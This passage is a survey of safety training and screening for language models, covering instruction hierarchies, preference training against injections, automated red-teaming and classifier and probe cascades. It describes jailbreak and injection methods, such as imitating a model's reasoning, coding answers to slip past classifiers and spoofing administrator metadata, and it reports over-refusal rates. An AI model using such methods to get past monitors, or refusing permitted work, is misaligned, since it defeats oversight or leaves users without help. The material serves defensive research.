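All these methods train a model on which answers to give, but not on the rules behind them. The model has to infer the policy from thousands of cases, and may infer it wrongly for a case unlike any of them. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method for models that reason in writing before they answer, which trains them on the text of the policy.

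The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers give a model a request and the relevant part of the safety policy, and have it reason about how the policy applies before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning that cites the policy, and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the grader judges to comply with the policy. The grader doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, so the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that only looks good.

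In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1-preview, its first reasoning model, scored 84 out of 100 on one of its hardest jailbreak tests, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. The models differed in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from studying the policy. The reasoning also gave attackers a new way to attack the model. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that included imitations of the model's reasoning after it had decided a request was acceptable. This cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's o1 from about 98% to below 2% on a set of dangerous requests disguised as teaching material. The method resembles prefilling, but the attacker writes only in the user's turn.

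A policy that the model can reason about also allows answers between full help and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI developed this idea for GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Refusal training asks whether the request is harmful, which is often impossible to say. A question about the energy needed to ignite a certain material could come from somebody planning a firework display or a bomb. Safe-completion training judges the answer, and rewards it with

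$$R = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ measures how helpful the answer is and $s$ how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer has an $s$ of zero and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because $h$ is low. The best score goes to an answer that helps as far as it safely can, perhaps with general principles and a pointer to the safety regulations. Yuan and colleagues found that this made models both safer and more helpful on such ambiguous questions, and that the remaining mistakes were less serious. It was designed for ambiguous requests, however, and an attacker who disguises a clearly harmful one is a different problem.

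### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures on how well training helps a model resist jailbreaks. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks generated by other models, then ran two jailbreak tests with the product's classifiers and other outer safeguards switched off.

The first is a static test, for which OpenAI had attacking models, including its automated red-teamer GPT-Red, write prompts to get harmful answers from earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each category come from a held-out attacker, whose attacks OpenAI did not use in training. The table gives the share of prompts for which each model refused unsafe help, with 95% confidence intervals for Astra. OpenAI does not report results for the held-out prompts separately, so the last column gives the lowest refusal rate Astra could have had on them given its total, which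 assumes that all of its failures were in that half.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, 95% interval | Astra, lowest possible on held-out half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6–98.7% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8–99.5% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5–96.8% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9–99.5% | 96.6% |
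| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% | 83.0% |

Astra's resistance therefore carried over to an attacker it had not trained against, where R2D2 had struggled. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, is much less informative. The attackers wrote these prompts to beat Sol and its predecessors, so Sol was bound to do badly, and OpenAI warns that its figures do not represent ordinary use. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra had the advantage of coming after these attacks. Prompts written to beat Astra would presumably give it a lower score.

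The gap between the two products is probably also smaller than the gap between the bare models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company concentrated on the outer safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested more in the model itself for Astra. The bare Sol therefore lacked the protection OpenAI had worked on most. OpenAI trains its models' refusals and its biological classifiers separately, so that the same attack is less likely to beat both.

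The second test is closer to a determined attack. Attacking models converse with Astra over several turns and change their strategy in response to its answers. None of these attackers were used in training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those that were. The score, $1-\text{ASR@}n$, is based on the worst of $n$ attempts, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score therefore falls as $n$ grows.

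OpenAI publishes these results as a graph, without figures in the text. Astra did better than earlier models, but the LessWrong commentary describes its worst-case rate in the graph as "far from 100%" and concludes that a determined attacker will succeed against the model. Such an attacker may still not get past the monitoring around it.

Training against jailbreaks did not improve every measure of safety. In cybersecurity, Astra averaged a safety score of 0.970 out of 1 on conversations drawn from real use, slightly below Sol's 0.983.

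### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model can raise its score on any of these jailbreak tests by refusing more requests of every kind, and early chat models often did. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

Refusals of harmless requests have become rare. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, without outer safeguards, on harmless questions about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It refused 0.03% of them, and gave harmless responses to 97.09% of a matching set of harmful requests. The harmful requests were plainly worded, so the second figure is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. Adding instructions can still change both rates. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the harmless requests and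 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of the harmful ones. Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat app raised these figures to 0.49% and 98.51%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. In biology, however, the share of harmless requests refused doubled from 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra in OpenAI's own test of the bare models. Two cheaper models of the same generation refused even more: 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's good jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

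SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a larger rise in refusals of harmless requests when it tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the outer safeguards.

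OpenAI has tried to concentrate some refusals on the accounts most likely to cause harm. It trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which it can switch on for users whose activity looks risky. Astra then refuses most of the requests it would normally accept for cybersecurity work that could help with either attack or defence. The stricter boundary may also be applied to a security researcher whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is imprecise.

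## Training models to ignore planted instructions

Refusal training gives a model little protection against prompt injection, because the planted instruction is often an ordinary, harmless request, such as forwarding an email or paying a bill. Refusing to continue is also a poor response, since the user still wants the original task done. Training against injections therefore has to teach a model whose instructions to follow, and how to continue the task while ignoring any others.

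### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's approach began with *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and tool output last. A lower-ranked instruction is called aligned if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. For example, a chatbot set up to sell cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to give gardening advice.

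Aligned and misaligned instructions need different training examples. For aligned instructions, the researchers use a model to write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. They place the parts at different ranks and teach the model being trained to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For misaligned instructions, they train it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen those instructions. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an order to print a greeting. The correct answer lists the verbs, including the one in the order.

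To train a model against indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues took existing examples of web browsing and used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant misleading instructions in the search results. They treated every instruction in web results as misaligned and trained the first model to give the same answer as before the tampering. They left jailbreaks and injections through other tools out of the training data to test whether the resistance would carry over. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, but the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

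The hierarchy did not stop attackers who could train against it. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5 with the hierarchy in place.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's more recent training, which has four ranks: system (OpenAI's own rules), developer, user and tool. They also state the rule for conflicts exactly. Start with the set $R$ of all possible responses and go through the ranks from the top. If $S_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, then

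$$R \leftarrow R \cap S_i \quad \text{whenever } R \cap S_i \neq \emptyset.$$

Each rank therefore narrows the choice, unless its instructions would leave no response at all, in which case the model ignores them.

If the developer wants answers in French and the user asks for a recipe, the permitted responses are recipes in French. If the user asks for English, no response satisfies both, and the developer's rule takes priority. Read literally, the formula would also permit a planted instruction that doesn't conflict with any higher-priority instruction, such as an order to send one extra email. Treating all instructions in tool output as misaligned prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from following the steps in a manual that the user has asked it to consult.

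Training on such conflicts can go wrong if a language model grades the answers and makes mistakes that the trained model can exploit, or if the trained model learns a crude shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as never revealing a PIN, and added tasks in which the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. A separate attacking model with fixed parameters tests its messages on the current version of the model being trained and revises them.

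This training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 in 71% of comparisons before the training and 66% after it.

These methods depend on the surrounding software labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to trust privileged roles also increases the influence of any outside text that ends up in one. A stronger hierarchy can therefore make a labelling mistake more dangerous.

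### Reserved tokens and preference pairs

Researchers outside OpenAI have developed a related approach on open-weight models. In *StruQ* (2024), a program called the front end puts the prompt and the data in separate sections before they reach the model, which learns to follow instructions only in the prompt section. Reserved tokens mark the boundaries, and a filter deletes these tokens from the untrusted data so that an attacker cannot forge a real boundary (*May I have your Attention?*, 2025). An attacker can still imitate a boundary in ordinary text, and Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that models easily mistake imitations for real boundaries.

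StruQ trains the model on inputs $x$ that contain planted instructions, with the answer to the real instruction, $y_w$, as the target. It minimises $-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the same loss as in refusal training, but with a useful answer in place of the refusal. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, report that attacks using optimised strings still succeeded more than half the time against StruQ. They suspect the loss is partly responsible, because it raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. A language model has so many possible answers that making one more likely may not make another much less likely.

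SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation. For any answer $y$, let

$$g(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta$ gives the answer's probability under the model in training and $p_0$ its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The value of $g$ shows how much likelier training has made the answer. With $y_l$ as the answer to the planted instruction, the loss is

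$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, as in the reward model's loss.

In one training pair from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), for example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data section contains the word "Omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is a history of yoga.

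Before training, the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the recipe and divides that of the yoga answer by 1,000, the input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.69 + 6.91) = 0.76$, and the loss falls to 0.38. Doubling the recipe's probability while leaving the yoga answer's unchanged would reduce the loss only to 0.66. Most of the improvement therefore comes from suppressing the yoga answer, which does not appear in StruQ's loss.

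SecAlign's training used only two simple kinds of handwritten injection, but the strongest attack its developers tried against a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters succeeded 8% of the time. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses preference pairs to train models on the instruction hierarchy. It pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the answers, so no human or model has to write them.

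Chen and colleagues found a serious side effect when they applied SecAlign to larger models and to agents. In the training examples, the planted instruction always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, one such model returned an empty answer.

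Meta-SecAlign places about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also takes the preferred and rejected answers from the model's own earlier output, so that training changes the model's style as little as possible. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The first column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack, and the other two give attack success rates on static tests.

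| Training | Tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks | InjecAgent attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
| Injections at the end, own answers | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Injections at either end, own answers | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Injections at either end, GPT-5's answers | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% |

As the second row shows, an attack success rate of zero means little by itself, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. These results also cover only static attacks. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues beat Meta-SecAlign almost every time, so a model trained on a few fixed kinds of injection may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to beat it.

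### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by training an attacker that keeps adapting. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. Most of the scenarios are ordinary training tasks, such as browsing, handling email or writing code, with an added place where an attacker could plausibly insert text. Each round has six steps.

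1. The software picks a task and a defending model.
2. It sets the threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls and is trying to achieve. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but never the file that holds the user's standing instructions. The goal might be to upload private data or delete a folder.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
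4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the final injection in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the validity check, the attacker could win easily by rewriting the whole conversation, and the defender would learn nothing about real attacks. The reward for finishing the task makes the defender less likely to avoid attacks by abandoning the task. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning became more resistant than those trained against a fixed one.

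GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. It does not release GPT-Red.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a July post about the same work, reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The attacker had not been trained on these scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it submitted a single untested attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

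In another trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator. The trial shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live system, although few outside attackers would have such a close copy to practise on.

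An early version of GPT-Red also found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently identified the same weakness. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI says the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer.

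The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, generated both the training data and much of the test data. A low failure rate shows that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red, but is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues did train GPT-5.6 on only the weaker half of a set of indirect injections and test it on the stronger half, and they kept some datasets and the whole area of coding agents out of training. On these held-out tests, the average share of attacks the model resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Training therefore improved resistance to attacks the model had not seen, but the results were far below the 99.95% it achieved on direct injections. Some grading errors also made a perfect score impossible.

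They also reran the human attacks from the public contest against GPT-5.6. After they corrected one grading error, no attack had succeeded. This test is independent of GPT-Red, but it is static, because the contestants wrote their attacks for older models.

GPT-6 Astra, trained with a further development of the same method, did better again on OpenAI's internal tests. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, which is presumably GPT-5.6 Sol's score. This cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. Both of Astra's figures are averages for a single attempt. If each indirect attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, a hundred attempts on one scenario would succeed at least once about 19% of the time.

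Attacks from another source also succeed more often than the internal average suggests. At an average success rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed in at most 3.1% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's curated attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5%. Astra is clearly harder to hijack than its predecessors, but its internal score is a poor guide to how well it will resist other attackers.

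### Many attacks, few techniques

An automatic attacker can produce thousands of successful injections that all use the same few tricks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November study of how this affects training. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The tools were RL-Hammer, which had beaten GPT-5, and PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning.

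An attack generator that scores better on the usual measures may not produce better training data. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful of these hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 47.5% of cases and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 27.5%.

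These percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on the untrained model. A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, although the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The comparison is between two trained models, so it does not show that training made either easier to hijack.

He and colleagues, who work at the same three universities, made that comparison in an earlier experiment. They added RL-Hammer's attacks to the training data for Qwen3-4B and found that most of these attacks followed two templates. Compared with the untrained model, training on this repetitive data reduced the average success rate of five unfamiliar families of attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but raised the success rate of one unfamiliar family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

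The likely cause is that once a trick works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, repeating it is the easiest way for the attacker to earn more reward. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) also argues that a red-teaming tool should find substantially different attacks, because developers reuse them as training data. AutoPI guides its search with a taxonomy of attack techniques.

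OpenAI had the same problem in early experiments with a single defender, where the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders with different weaknesses. When they replayed attacks found against one of nine defenders on the other eight, many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to that defender. However, they judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks on any one model mostly by reading examples, and they do not report how many distinct techniques its training data contains.

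### Checking each action against the task

The methods above mostly train a model to recognise text that it should not obey. He et al. argue that this favours the attacker, who controls that text and can keep rewording it. The user's request stays the same, so they train the agent to compare its next action with that request. Before each tool call, their method, RETA, has the agent use its reasoning to identify anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect it and to confirm that the planned action follows from the user's task alone.

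RETA first trains an attacker that earns a reward for success and another for variety. A language model describes the technique behind each injection, and the software tries to explain that description as a combination of techniques already on file. Another model rates the explanation from 1 (poor) to 5 (complete). If the rating is $s$, the reward for variety is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

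A reworded copy of a known technique scores 5 and gets no reward, while a technique not covered by the file gets the full reward of 1. Successful new techniques are added to the file, so repeating them later brings a smaller reward. The second stage trains the agent on all the successful attacks, with separate rewards for ignoring the planted task, finishing the user's task and carrying out both checks in its reasoning.

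He and colleagues then tested the agents with six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases per model. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 32.1% with no defence, 12.5% with Meta-SecAlign and 2.92% with RETA. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 14.2%, 5.00% and 3.75%. Each rate is based on 240 trials, so RETA stopped 23 more attacks than Meta-SecAlign on Qwen (7 succeeded instead of 30), but only three more on Llama (9 instead of 12).

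A separate comparison on Qwen suggests that the reasoning itself helps. Supervised training on attacks cut the success rate of unfamiliar static attacks to 19.6%, and adding the reasoning checks cut it further to 4.19%. Against an adaptive evolutionary search, adding the checks cut the rate from 40% to 27.5%.

The extra caution reduces task completion. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen agent completed 55.8% of the users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign. The reasoning also makes each step slower and uses more tokens. In some of the remaining failures, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted but carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use information that the task required.

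That second failure points to a limit of the approach. When a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, the user authorises the payment, but the amount has to come from a file that somebody else wrote. The agent must accept that figure to complete the task, so an attacker who can edit the notice can change the payment without planting an instruction.

The November study also tested PIPETTE, which closely resembles RETA. According to Zorz, ready-made AgentDojo attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained with it. Attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases. Without attacks, the trained Qwen model completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86% before training, so this version at least does not seem to make the agent overly cautious on ordinary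 tasks.

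## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Training always leaves some chance of a harmful answer, so developers of the most capable models also run safety classifiers. An attacker then needs a prompt that gets the main model to comply and also looks harmless to the classifier.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

To build Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025), for example, Sharma and colleagues first wrote a constitution, a list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. It allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude used the list to write many example requests and answers in every category. The researchers then added translations of these examples and versions rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise forbidden content in many forms.

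The developers train two classifiers on the generated examples. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. The training data also includes harmless questions written by a contractor, to reduce false positives. If a new kind of attack appears, the developers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

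Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, answer ten dangerous questions. Nobody won the prize of up to $15,000. However, the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical.

Sharma and colleagues tested a version that uses less compute on 10,000 jailbreak prompts generated by software. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The test used a fixed set of prompts, although some were designed to get around classifiers.

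In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants got through all eight, none of them before the sixth day. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have responded to the attacks.

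### Reading the request and answer together

Further tests showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, while others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

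The first improvement in Constitutional Classifiers++ was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Reading both together makes a coded answer much easier to recognise, because the request contains the instruction to use the code.

In a comparison of the old and new systems, paid red-teamers sought answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answer. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. A technique that produced harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that did so for all eight was classed as a universal jailbreak.

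Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt, but it needed more computation.

### Saving computation with a cascade

A cascade saves computation by having a cheap classifier pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first stage escalates a share $q$ of exchanges, the expected cost per exchange is

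$$E[C] = c_1 + q\,c_2 .$$

The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting the second stage's compute, $c_2$, to 1 gives $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$, so the cascade should use 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the first stage's compute.

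This system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but only part of the reduction came from the cascade. A newer, better-optimised model in the second stage would have cut computation to a third by itself.

### Linear probes

The next step was to replace the first stage with a linear probe. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token $t$, the probe's raw score $z_t$ and its probability of harm $p_t$ are

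$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token as it arrives. Suppose that two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one of them turns to weapons. If all tokens counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weight each token's contribution to the loss by

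$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens that the probe considers harmless now count for very little, so it can score the shared opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should, because a single alarm can stop an answer. The averaging keeps one odd token from setting off the alarm.

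On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, this probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. However, it flagged more harmless science requests. In an earlier, simpler experiment, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did only about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

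The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted combination of the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

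With $c_1$ close to zero, the expected computation falls from $0.43\,c_2$ to about $0.055\,c_2$, which is roughly the eightfold saving that the researchers measured between their last two systems. The table compares all four systems, with the computation of the separate classifiers set to 100.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
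| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier and about 29-fold relative to the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

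In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The evidence that this system is more robust than its predecessors is rather weak, however. If it were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, so not all the systems faced the same test.

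Contest participants can also miss jailbreaks that a more determined attacker would find. None found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### How many harmless conversations are blocked

Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because most people use these products for harmless purposes. In ten million harmless conversations, a rate of 0.38% would block 38,000 and a rate of 0.05% would block 5,000.

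The rates usually quoted for the 2025 system and its successor, 0.38% and 0.05%, exaggerate the improvement. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals of about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the newer system flagged during a month of running on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. It presumably includes some harmful requests that the system was right to flag.

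Even if a classifier blocks only 0.05% of harmless conversations, most of the conversations it blocks could be harmless. Suppose it screens ten million harmless conversations and 1,000 dangerous ones, and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. It would then block 950 dangerous conversations and 5,000 harmless ones, so 84% of its blocks would be mistakes. A developer might accept this to prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it widened the margin around dangerous subjects for Claude Fable 5.

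### Probes at other companies

Google uses probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and uses a language model for the cases in between. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash did on its own, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

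The main difficulty was long inputs. Training on them costs more than ten times as much, and probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging the scores of all tokens can hide a harmful paragraph in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead. These probes did better on long inputs, but the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

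Agents are harder to monitor because a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and mix harmful steps with ordinary ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, which a linear probe does not. The researchers divided agent sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages so it would learn where harm occurs.

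With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model used as a classifier, caught 72.7%. With a limit of 1%, the probe caught only 65.0%. The comparison with Kimi K3 favours the probe, because the same labelling system produced the probe's training labels and the test labels.

Many of the harmless sessions in that test were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, the probe raised false alarms in 0.56% at the looser setting and 0.09% at the stricter one. Kimi K3 raised fewer, in 0.03% of sessions at the looser setting and none at the stricter one.

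Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on Beam from an automated red-teamer. At the looser setting, the probe reduced the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the experiment does not show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

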